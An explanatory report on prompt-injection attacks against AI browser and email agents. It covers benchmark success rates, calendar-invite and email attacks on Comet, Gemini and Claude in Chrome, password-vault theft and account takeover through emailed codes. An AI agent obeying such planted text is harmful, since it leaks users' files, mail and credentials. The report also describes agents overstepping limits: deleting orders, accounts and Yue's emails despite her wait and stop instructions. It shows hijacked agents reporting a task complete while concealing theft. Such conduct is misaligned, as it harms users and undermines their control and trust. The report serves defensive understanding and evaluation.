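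Attacks planted in emails succeeded in 2 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 per cent with GPT-5.3-Codex. Each model was tested on only 50 email attacks, once each, so the 2 per cent is a single success. Attacks on a public web page that the agent consulted as reference material never worked on four of the models, but succeeded 20 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

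All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model because OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model in the same role as messages from the user. A stranger in the group could therefore give the agent orders just by mentioning it. These attacks substantially raised the overall success rates, which ranged from 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without them, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 2 per cent.

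Zhao and colleagues then added an input filter and a set of rules for the agent's actions, which together stopped every attack on GPT-5.3-Codex. They wrote some of the rules for the resources and attacks in the test, and they don't claim the defence would work in general.

### A program that searches for attacks

A patient attacker can study an agent and improve the planted text after each failure. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this process. The program monitors an agent during an ordinary task, picks out places the agent encounters where a stranger could write, and tries an attack there. If the attack fails, the program revises the text or moves to another place. While searching, it can read the traffic between the agent and its model, which a real attacker could do with their own copy of the agent. The finished attack requires only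 an ordinary account on the website.

The researchers, from Northeastern University and Mozilla, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B on four sites in a closed environment. They report 44 complete attacks, and their published results add up to 100 runs, so the search achieved the attacker's goal in 44 per cent of runs. Each run could include several failed attempts. All three models are well behind the best of 2026.

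On a marketplace site, the user asked the agent to browse listings and enquire about an item. In three of five runs, the agent removed a competing seller's listing, and in one it changed the email address on the user's account. Another attack began on the marketplace and led the agent to a separate database application. The agent logged in there with stored credentials and, in two of five runs, deleted a table of orders.

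Models that are easy to divert may differ in how often they complete the attacker's task. When attackers planted text to make the agent delete the user's forum account, GPT-4o began to follow it in all five runs but deleted the account in only one. GPT-4.1 began to follow it in four runs and deleted the account in all four. GPT-4o was more likely to stop midway and return to the user's task, especially before an action it couldn't undo.

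Agent-E had a lower injection rate than the Browser Use harness in Wu and colleagues' test of fixed attacks, but it did worse in MUZZLE, which searches for attacks adaptively. When Syros and colleagues ran both harnesses with GPT-4o on a code-hosting site, the search produced seven complete attacks in 15 runs against Agent-E and three in 15 against Browser Use. A possible explanation is that Agent-E's page filter removes many fixed attacks, but an adaptive search can find text that passes. In Agent-E, one component plans and another operates the browser. The planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it has no view of what the browser component does once planted text has taken it over. The samples are small, but the results are a reason not to choose a harness based on fixed attacks alone.

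### Hijacks that leave the user's task intact

A user is more likely to notice a hijack if the agent abandons the original request. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed to make the agent return to the user's task afterwards. The tests ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on extended versions of WASP's sites. On the GitLab copy, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 50 per cent of short tasks, 58 per cent of medium ones and 67 per cent of long ones. Each percentage appears to be based on only 24 cases.

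These rates are much higher than the 17 per cent that o1 reached in WASP, partly because Liu and colleagues simplified the steps the attacker's goal required. They did this so that an agent would not appear safe just because it lacked the skill to complete the attack. Their results therefore better indicate what might happen with a more competent agent that was equally easy to divert.

On long tasks across both WASP sites, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 57 per cent of runs, and in five out of six of those it also completed the user's task. In those cases, the user would have received the expected answer and might have had no reason to check the rest of the session. On medium-length tasks, the agent also completed the user's task in about half of the successful attacks.

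Warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the rate of completed attacks on the long GitLab tasks from 67 per cent to between 13 and 29 per cent. But the planted text still diverted the agent at some point in more than 90 per cent of cases, and the agent completed fewer of the user's own tasks.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

These tests measure attack success differently, so their results don't show that Opus 5 is hundreds of times safer than DeepSeek-V3.1. The 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 is the chance that one fixed attack works at the first attempt. The 67 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 comes from up to three planted texts per task, written for the sites in the test, with the attacker's goal made easier. MUZZLE counts searches that can retry failed attacks, and Wu and colleagues exclude tasks that the agent couldn't do. Most of these conditions stay the same only in comparisons within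 one test, such as the one between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even two adaptive browser tests may use different units. Anthropic reported that attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0 per cent of cases without safeguards and 1.4 per cent with its improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but these rates are shares of the individual attacks that the model encountered. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be far higher. It would be about 76 per cent if the model encountered 100 attacks in each environment and each had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success. It could be close to 1.4 per cent if the successes were concentrated in a few easy environments. Comparing this result with the zero across 129 scenarios requires knowing which unit each figure used.

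### One hostile page and a hundred

A small risk adds up if an agent meets many hostile pages. Suppose each page has a chance *p* of hijacking the agent. The agent gets past one page with probability 1 − *p*, and if the pages are independent, it gets past *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hijack is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each hostile page has a 1 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, independent of the others, the chance of at least one hijack across 100 pages is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, it would be about 18 per cent.

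Published results for repeated attacks can be used to check the formula. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates from an older Gray Swan test of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
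| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if an agent always failed in 1 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, its average failure rate would be 1 per cent whether the attacker tried each scenario once or 100 times. Real agents are somewhere between this extreme and full independence between attempts. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal, as it raised the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 3.1 to 20.0 per cent.

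Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. If an attacker copies one effective text to thousands of pages, every user of the same agent faces the same weakness. The average risk per page may be unchanged, but successful attacks then happen close together and can affect many people before the developer responds.

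### From test pages to ordinary browsing

All these rates apply to hostile pages, and most pages are not hostile. If a share *h* of pages is hostile and an attack on a hostile page works with probability *p*, the risk per page is *h* × *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 1,000 carries an attack and that each attack works 1 per cent of the time. An agent that opens 10,000 pages would meet about ten attacks and have a roughly 10 per cent chance of being hijacked at least once. If only one page in 100,000 were hostile, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

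The average share of hostile pages, however, is a poor guide to how often an agent with access to email will be attacked. Anyone who knows the email address can send a message, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to visit a particular website. People who hold valuable accounts may receive many more attacks than the average user, and those attacks may be written for them. But test attacks are often stronger than typical ones. Gray Swan's set, for example, contains only attacks that had already worked well across models.

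Planted instructions on a live website are evidence that someone tried to influence an agent, but not that the attempt succeeded. To confirm a loss, an investigator would have to establish that an agent read the text, that the text caused the agent's action, and that the user did not want that action. The website's records may not help much, because the agent's clicks in a logged-in session look like the user's. A record of the agent's steps and a copy of the page from that time would be much better evidence.

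None of the tests described here documents a loss to an ordinary user. Researchers ran them in closed environments, on copied sites or in accounts they controlled, and LayerX's attack on Claude in Chrome was also a demonstration. Zhao and colleagues came closest to ordinary conditions by using live accounts, but they caution that this cannot replace long-term measurement across different organisations. Counting user complaints wouldn't supply the missing data either, because Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some victims would see their task completed and have nothing to report.

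## Calendar invitations that carry instructions

By sending an invitation, a stranger can write the title, location and description of an event in someone's calendar. People routinely ask agents what is on their calendars, and an agent usually reads the whole entry, while a busy person may look only at the title and time. Google's Gemini, for example, reads titles, times, attendees and descriptions to answer questions about a schedule, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026).

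### Who can add an event

Google Calendar lets users choose which invitations it adds automatically. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, the "From everyone" setting adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address. A second setting adds only invitations from known senders, and a third adds them only after the user responds to the emailed invitation. 9to5Google reports that known senders include contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the user has dealt with before.

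Some organisations have moved to the stricter setting. Mount Holyoke College made it the default on 1 December 2025, according to its page *Manage Google Calendar to block spam*, and Brown University warns that switching back allows scammers to add fake events. Since 14 August 2026, administrators of Google's business accounts have been able to restrict which options their users can choose, according to a notice reposted by TheNote. The notice lists "From everyone" as the default.

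The known-sender rule is only a partial defence. An invitation from a stranger still arrives by email, where an agent with access to the mailbox can read it. Some attackers also know their victims. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) mentions a spouse or boss who wants to know where someone is, and a former friend planning a burglary.

### A job interview in Comet

On 22 October 2025 Zenity Labs, the research arm of a firm that sells security for AI agents, reported to Perplexity that a calendar invitation could make the Comet browser leak files from a user's computer. It published the attack in March 2026. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test in which an attacker's Google account sent a victim's account an invitation to a job interview, with plausible names, an agenda and a time. The planted instructions were further down the description, where a person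 would have to scroll to see them.

The user asked Comet to accept the meeting, which should have taken one click. But part of the planted text was written to look like a button for accepting, and the agent followed it to the attacker's website. A button on that site took the agent to an address beginning with "file://", which browsers use to display files on the user's computer. The agent then searched the folders and read a file. Finally, it opened a web address that contained the file's contents, and the attacker's server recorded the address.

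The researchers had put dummy credentials in the file. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning only after the data had been sent. In another, it worked in the background and displayed no warning.

Runs in TRAP, the benchmark on cloned websites, ended when the agent clicked a planted button or link. Zenity's attack is an example of what can happen next, because Comet kept following instructions on the attacker's page. Zenity Labs says it refined the text until it worked reliably with many harmless requests, but it gives no attack success rate, so we can't tell how often this would happen.

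### From the calendar to the password vault

A second attack targeted 1Password, a password manager that stores a user's log-ins in an encrypted vault, and used no local files. Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires both the account password and a long Secret Key. But once the user had unlocked the browser extension, it could sign the browser in to 1Password's website automatically. In the tested configuration, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours.

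Zenity Labs' companion article, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes how another invitation led Comet to the open vault. The agent searched for a saved login, revealed the password and sent it and the username to the attacker, again inside a web address. It then returned to the calendar and told the user it had completed the task.

In a longer version, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account itself. It also sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key, which are needed along with the new password to sign in elsewhere. Zenity Labs notes that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, would have kept the attacker out. A company's single sign-on system would have prevented the password change unless an administrator approved it. Neither measure would have prevented the theft of individual log-ins from the open vault.

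1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. In its advisory, Hall and Sen's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (2026), the company says that the attack bypassed no security controls and that the extension cannot export a whole vault at once. Both points seem correct, but the second offers limited reassurance because an agent in the web vault can open entries one by one, and an attacker who has taken over the account no longer needs the extension.

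### What the user had to do

Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click", and many reports repeated the term. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says attackers could steal credentials "without user interaction". TechRadar uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the victim did not have to run a malicious command or program.

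For the attacks to work, the user had to ask Comet to accept or otherwise handle the invitation, so the demonstration does not show that simply receiving it was dangerous. The user also had to be logged in to the calendar in Comet, and the second attack required an installed and unlocked 1Password extension. After making the request, the user did not have to click or approve anything. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* more accurately reports that the user had to accept the invitation, though asking Comet to accept it was enough.

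Nassi and colleagues use the term "1/2-click" for their similar attacks on Gemini. The user has to act, but asking an assistant about the day's meetings is so common that an attacker can expect it to happen soon. Zenity's attack probably required slightly more luck, since the user had to delegate a particular invitation. The attack would become zero-click in the ordinary sense if an agent handled new invitations on a schedule.

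### What Perplexity and 1Password changed

According to Zenity Labs, Perplexity classed the file attack as critical and released a fix on 23 January 2026. Within four days, the researchers had bypassed it by writing the file address differently. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked.

The final fix is a coded limit, meaning software that blocks an action regardless of the model's output. It stops the agent from opening local files, though users still can. Because the limit does not depend on recognising planted text, new wording should not get around it, but the failed first patch shows that programmers can leave gaps in a coded limit.

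The default remedies for the vault attack were weaker. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. These changes make attacks harder but still depend on the software recognising a dangerous page or action. Perplexity also added a setting that disables the agent on chosen websites. Zenity Labs says this setting would have stopped the whole attack if someone had already added 1Password.

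1Password added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in to its website, and users can require the extension to ask before it fills in a login. But automatic sign-in was still on by default when Zenity Labs published its findings, and The Decoder noted that the default configuration remained exposed. Users who had never heard of the attack were therefore the least likely to have changed these settings.

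1Password has since designed a different arrangement for Anthropic's agent, Claude. The company says Claude requests access, the user approves it in 1Password's desktop app, and 1Password fills in the credentials without showing them to the agent. This keeps the password out of the model's input, so planted text can't make the model repeat it. The agent can still misuse the account once it is signed in.

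### The earlier attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues reported similar attacks to Google in February 2025, eight months before Zenity's report on Comet. Stav Cohen worked on both projects, so they were not fully independent. Nassi's team tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. These products used built-in tools to read and change the calendar instead of clicking through its web pages, so they were not browser agents.

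In most of the demonstrations, the attacker put the instructions in an event's title. When the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, it deleted one of them at random. The researchers also made it add events and send the titles of six meetings to an outside website. In other tests, Gemini turned on a boiler, opened a window and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. Gemini took some of these actions only after the user had thanked it.

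The researchers demonstrated 11 of the study's 14 attack scenarios on Google's real products, using their own accounts. They took one of the others from someone else's earlier work and only described the remaining two, phishing and a worm that would spread by email. In a statement included in the paper, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", which is a poor description of attacks that the researchers had recorded on video.

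Google nevertheless treated the report as urgent. It extended confirmations to risky actions involving work data, other applications and household devices, and improved its detection of suspicious links. It also added a classifier limit, in which a model judges whether content or an action looks harmful. Google said it had tested these defences by repeating the original attacks and many variations. The researchers estimated that suitable defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they did so by scoring defences they had proposed and didn't test the ones Google had installed.

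In January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported another way to bypass Gemini's defences. The attacker put instructions in an event's description, and when the user asked Gemini about the schedule, it summarised private meetings and wrote the summary into a new event. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) says the attacker received the data through that event's description. Here too the user had to ask a question first, although SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says the attack worked "without user interaction".

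Google has since mitigated this flaw as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). These attacks are not evidence that today's Gemini would fail in the same way. But Miggo's attack came about seven months after Google described its new defences, so passing tests based on one set of attacks did not protect Gemini from a later one.

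### Harm inside the calendar

An attacker can do damage within the calendar alone. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from Gemini's built-in tools. A browser agent that can use the same calendar controls could probably cause the same effects, but this is an inference.

| Effect | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of meeting titles or summaries | Demonstrated | Nassi and colleagues; Miggo, as reported by SecurityWeek |
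| Disclosure of where someone will be and with whom | Inferred | Gemini could read attendees and event details |
| Deleted or added events | Demonstrated | Nassi and colleagues |
| Moved meetings | Inferred | Gemini had a tool for changing meetings |
| Invitations that pass planted text to colleagues | Inferred | Gemini could create events |
| Recurring events that present the text again | Inferred | One event could act on more than one request |

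Calendar data is unusually sensitive because it describes future events. A stolen entry can show where someone will be on Thursday evening, and that their house may be empty then. The attendee list can also reveal a job search, a legal dispute or merger talks, even if the event is titled only "catch-up".

Nassi and colleagues rate the operational harm of a deleted meeting as minor, because the user can reschedule it. This is reasonable for a weekly team meeting if the user notices in time, but less convincing for a court hearing or a medical appointment that took months to get. A moved meeting may be harder to notice than a deleted one, since the event is still there and looks normal. If the user organised the meeting, the change may also reach all the guests, who have no reason to doubt it.

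Planted text could spread if a hijacked agent created an event that contained it and invited the user's colleagues. The known-sender rule would not help much, because the invitation would come from someone in the same organisation. Two of the Gemini researchers had earlier shown that a worm could spread between email assistants, but none of the calendar studies demonstrated one that spread through invitations.

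Whether such a worm would keep spreading depends on how many new hijacks each hijack causes. If a hijacked agent invites *k* colleagues, a share *q* of them have an agent that reads the event, and each reading causes a hijack with probability *p*, the average number of new hijacks is *k* × *q* × *p*. The worm tends to die out if this average is below one. With 50 invitations, a fifth of colleagues using such agents and a 1 per cent success rate, the average is 0.1. With a 20 per cent success rate it is 2, so the number of newly hijacked agents would initially double with each round. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that lowering the success rate could stop an outbreak even if some attacks still succeed.

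Recurring events give the attacker repeated attempts against the same person. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the text planted in the Gemini study could take effect whenever the user asked about calendar events, though not reliably. A one-off meeting soon falls outside the dates people ask about, but a weekly one keeps reappearing. If each reading had an independent 1 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, a weekly event would have about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, as it was in the tests of repeated attacks. Deleting only this week's meeting would leave the others in place.

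Checking an invitation before accepting it may not be enough either, because the organiser can usually edit the event afterwards and could add instructions to a harmless description. None of the calendar studies tested this.

### Without access to local files

One could object to treating Comet as a warning about browser agents in general, because Perplexity made an avoidable mistake. An agent doesn't need to read the user's disk to accept meetings, but Zenity Labs found that Comet's agent could open local folders whenever it judged that a task required it. The eventual fix also shows that Perplexity could remove this access without removing the agent.

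The objection is correct about local files. Chrome's Gemini panel also had a flaw that exposed them, but this is weak evidence of a shared problem because the attacker needed the victim to have installed a malicious browser extension, which could then take over the panel. A calendar invitation alone would not have worked. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw, and Google fixed it in January 2026.

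But Zenity's second attack relied on the logged-in session, the stranger's text and the agent's ability to open a web address, so it did not need local files. Michael Bargury, the company's chief technology officer, said in a company press release, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". His claim is too strong for the file attack, which a coded limit stopped. It is more plausible for the underlying hijack, because blocking file addresses does not help the model tell a stranger's instruction from a legitimate step in the task.

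The vault attack also depended on avoidable settings, such as automatic sign-in. Without a password manager, a hijacked agent could still reach whatever other accounts were open in the browser, including email and shops. The potential harm would depend on the product. Zenity says it found related problems in browsers from several companies, but those browsers would not necessarily all have exposed the same files or passwords.

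Both Comet attacks had to open an outside address to deliver the stolen data, so keeping the agent on the calendar's own site while it handled an invitation would have stopped them. An agent restricted in this way could still delete or move a meeting, or copy private details into an event that someone else can see. Asking the user to confirm each change could prevent this, if the request showed which event would change, what the agent would write there and who could read it.

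## What a hijacked or mistaken agent can do in an email account

Keeping the agent on one site would have stopped both calendar attacks on Comet, but it gives much weaker protection in a mailbox. A hijacked agent that cannot open any other site can still email stolen text to the attacker. Most websites also use email for account recovery, so an attacker who can read a mailbox can often take over accounts that the agent never opened.

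### Why email matters more than other accounts

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the agent that reads the mailbox. Calendar users can refuse invitations from unknown senders, but few people could do the same with email, because they would miss messages from new clients, schools and hospitals. Spam filters remove some hostile mail, but a short, friendly message containing planted text may look ordinary.

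Most mailboxes hold years of private records, such as contracts, medical letters and payslips. The user has probably forgotten many of them, but an agent can search them all quickly.

Whatever the agent sends goes out in the user's name. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a report from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers at Zenity made Claude's browser extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Such emails come from the user's real account, so they pass the checks that mail services use to detect forged senders. People who know the user are also more likely to trust them. The same applies to the WhatsApp messages that Zenity made Atlas send to a victim's contacts.

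Finally, websites treat access to the mailbox as proof of identity. If a user forgets a password, the site emails a link or a one-time code, and whoever reads that email can choose a new password.

Exposing an email account may be as dangerous as exposing a bank account, because banks usually run their own checks before they transfer money, while a mail service lets a logged-in user read, send and delete without further proof of identity. However, access to email does not always give access to all of a person's other accounts. If a company manages its employees' log-ins centrally, an emailed link may not be enough to reset any of their work accounts.

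### From a summary to a copied inbox

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published on 5 August 2026, describes how a single email led Claude to run a program that the researchers controlled. They sent a Gmail account a friendly note in which "John" suggested meeting for coffee. The email also contained text hidden from human readers, some of which imitated a conversation between the user and Claude. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, it mistook the hidden text for a genuine request and ran the program.

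Claude could do this because its extension includes a tool for running scripts, the small programs that make web pages work. A script in a Gmail tab runs in the user's logged-in session, so Gmail treats its requests as the user's. The same-origin policy offered no protection because the user's agent ran the script within Gmail.

The program collected the senders, subjects and full text of the emails and sent them to the researchers' server. Claude then wrote the summary the user had asked for, so the user had no obvious reason to check anything. Zenity Labs says the attack worked whether Claude was set to act freely or to ask before acting.

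In a further stage, the program gave the researchers' account permission to edit every file in the user's Google Drive. This gave them ongoing access, unlike a copy of the inbox, which includes mail only up to the moment it was made. Zenity Labs points out that the access would continue even if the user discovered the attack, changed their password, forced a log-out on every device and reset their second login factor.

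The Drive stage required the user to approve a plan that included Google Drive. A careful user who had asked only about email might have questioned that plan. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls the whole chain zero-click, but the term fits copying the inbox better than sharing the files. As with the calendar attacks, Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so the working demonstration may have followed many failed attempts.

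### Codes that open other accounts

The researchers next used the mailbox to enter accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. For Slack, they started a login from their own server with the victim's email address, and Slack emailed the victim a code. The program in the victim's browser was watching Gmail for the code and sent it to the researchers. They entered it and were logged in as the victim, so they could read the message history and write to colleagues.

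The attack on X began with a password reset request, and the program again found the emailed code and forwarded it. Claude.ai emails users a login link, and the researchers used the contents of that email to open a session. This gave them access to the victim's earlier chats and uploaded files, and to any services connected to Claude, which can include Gmail and Google Drive. Such a connection might give an attacker another way back into the mailbox after the user removed the hostile program, although Zenity did not demonstrate this.

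A second login factor protects an account only if an attacker who gets past the first factor still lacks the second. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-100 chance of stealing a user's password and, independently, a one-in-100 chance of reading their email. If the site requires both the password and an emailed code, the chance of a break-in is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

But if the site also lets users reset the password by email, the mailbox provides both factors, and the chance rises to about one in 100. The code expires quickly, but that does not help much because a program can forward it within seconds.

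SC Media reports that the hijacked agent could get past multi-factor authentication by waiting for codes. In the Slack and Claude.ai demonstrations, however, the researchers needed only the emailed code or link, not a password. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence against relying on email to prove identity, but they do not show that every second factor fails.

A login that requires a physical security key or a code from an app on the user's phone would be harder to steal, because the agent can't read either of them in the mailbox. A code sent by text message helps too, unless the user's messages also appear in the browser. But these methods add little if the site lets people who say they have lost their phone recover the account by email. No login factor protects accounts that are already open in the same browser.

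Many services send an email after a new login or a password change, which gives the user a chance to react. An agent that can delete mail could remove this warning before the user sees it. Zenity does not describe doing this, but many email agents already have the access it would require.

### Anthropic's response

Zenity submitted its first report to Anthropic on 27 December 2025, and a second, describing the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, which handles such reports for software companies, closed the second as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first was closed as "Informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but need no fix. Anthropic said the same day that the second report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs wrote in August that the risks "persist to this day".

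Anthropic had some grounds for treating the underlying problem as known, since in November 2025 it had already described every web page an agent visits as a possible route for attack. But the report also demonstrated a combination of powers that let a stranger's text start a program inside the user's mailbox. Anthropic could limit that combination in code without first solving prompt injection, so the label seems too dismissive of the account takeovers.

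SC Media reports that Google was the only one of five browser-agent makers to patch every flaw Zenity had reported. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, some companies argued that their agents were working as intended. CTech also reports that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding that week. Zenity sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits from attention to them, but this doesn't make its demonstrations false.

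Anthropic strengthened its general defences that August, when it made the extension available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two safeguards that use classifiers, but does not mention Zenity. Probes scan emails and pages for likely injections and warn Claude about them. A second classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request, and blocks the action if the two don't match.

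Anthropic tested these safeguards against stronger attacks than before, supplied by professional testers. Attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 16.7 per cent with the best safeguards from November 2025. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model when Zenity filed its reports, and the safeguards of that period did very little against attacks of this quality. Anthropic had earlier reported a success rate of 1.4 per cent for attacks on the same model with safeguards. The tests differ in several ways, but the gap suggests the older attacks made the safeguards look better than they were.

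The newer results are much better. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8 per cent of cases. With both the probes and the action classifier, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic considers low-severity.

It's unclear from these results whether Zenity's attack still works, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it tested that attack. The action classifier ought to block the sharing of Drive files, since summarising emails doesn't require it. Copying the inbox may be harder to catch, because Claude has to read the emails to summarise them. In Zenity's attack, the theft also happened inside a program that Claude had started, and a check on Claude's own actions may not cover that.

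### The Comet audit

An attacker can also reach a mailbox through a web page, without sending any email. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser, which Perplexity hired the security firm to test in April 2025, before its launch. In each attack, a user who was logged in to Gmail asked the assistant to summarise a web page that the testers controlled. The page presented opening Gmail as a step in writing the summary, and the agent copied emails from the account and sent them to the testers' server.

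The testers built five such attacks using four kinds of false authority. The planted text posed as instructions for summarising the page, a security check, a system message or a message from the user. In one attack, a fake user message gave the agent permission to share personal information, and a second page then used that permission. In another, the agent sent the emails to a fake checking service, which replied that the content was safe.

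The agent recognised one false system message as fraudulent but obeyed another that differed only in minor spelling details, which Trail of Bits found surprising. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that try each attack in only one wording, since an agent that resists one version may obey another that a person would consider the same.

The audit's attacks should be easier to stop than Zenity's. Summarising a web page doesn't require access to email, so a limit enforced in code that kept the agent on the page's own site would have prevented all five thefts. Trail of Bits similarly recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its core function. This advice is harder to apply to an assistant whose core function is to read email, because the user's task requires the same access that the attacker wants.

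Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. But in October 2025, about six months after the audit, Zenity reported its calendar attack on Comet, which used a different route.

### The resignation letter

An attacker can do serious damage through email without stealing anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the agent in Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contained a hostile email with instructions for the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. The agent came across this email while working on the task, treated the instructions as authoritative, and sent the letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

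OpenAI found the attack with a language model that it had trained to hijack its agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. The model could test a draft attack in a simulation, read how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its model has an advantage over a real attacker. The company says the model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

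OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI says the updated agent detected the planted email and warned the user. This is a modest achievement, because the agent had been trained against this class of attack. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

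OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for planted text to influence the agent. It acknowledges that narrow requests make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk. The attack in the test worked even though the user had asked for something quite specific.

The post also says that agents should ask for confirmation before they send an email, but it doesn't say whether the request failed to appear in the demonstration or the user approved the letter.

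OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, but the problem it described is not limited to that browser. After Zenity published its own attacks on Atlas, a spokesperson told reporters that an update from earlier in 2026 had addressed the issue and also protected the new ChatGPT app, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*.

### An inbox deleted without an attacker

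In February 2026 an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it not to act without her approval. No one had planted text to hijack it. Yue was using OpenClaw, which Zhao and colleagues also tested. OpenClaw does not have to click through a mail website, so the case is evidence about agents in general more than about browser agents.

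Yue had first tried the agent on a less important test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. She then connected it to her much larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026), but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

Yue saw on her phone what was happening and tried to stop the agent. HackerNoon reports that she typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

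The published accounts all draw on Yue's own posts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also differ on the extent of the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails. A headline in LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* refers to the "entire inbox", but the article says the agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails.

The instruction was probably lost during compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. LatestLY reports that the failure occurred during compaction of the large inbox. If the summary kept the task of cleaning up the inbox but left out the instruction to wait, the model would have continued with no record of that instruction.

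This would also explain why weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem. A small inbox may never produce enough text to trigger compaction, so the agent could follow the instruction in every test and lose it on the first day of real use. A better test would have used a copied mailbox as large as the real one.

Several accounts describe the agent as disobedient. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says that it "ignored her commands". That description is misleading if the first command was no longer in the model's input. It may fit Yue's later messages better, but some harnesses hold new messages until the agent has finished its current series of actions. If this one did, the model would not have seen those messages in time.

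In both cases, the protection depended on the model reading a sentence and acting on it. A coded limit would have been more reliable. Mail services can let a program read messages without letting it delete them, and an agent with read-only access could still have suggested what to remove. A stop button that ends the program directly would also have worked whatever the model did, as shutting down the processes did.

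Anthropic's action classifier compares each action with the user's original request, so in principle it could catch this kind of error as well as an attack. To do so, it would have to keep the original request separate from the conversation. If it used the same shortened summary as the agent, it would not flag the deletions.

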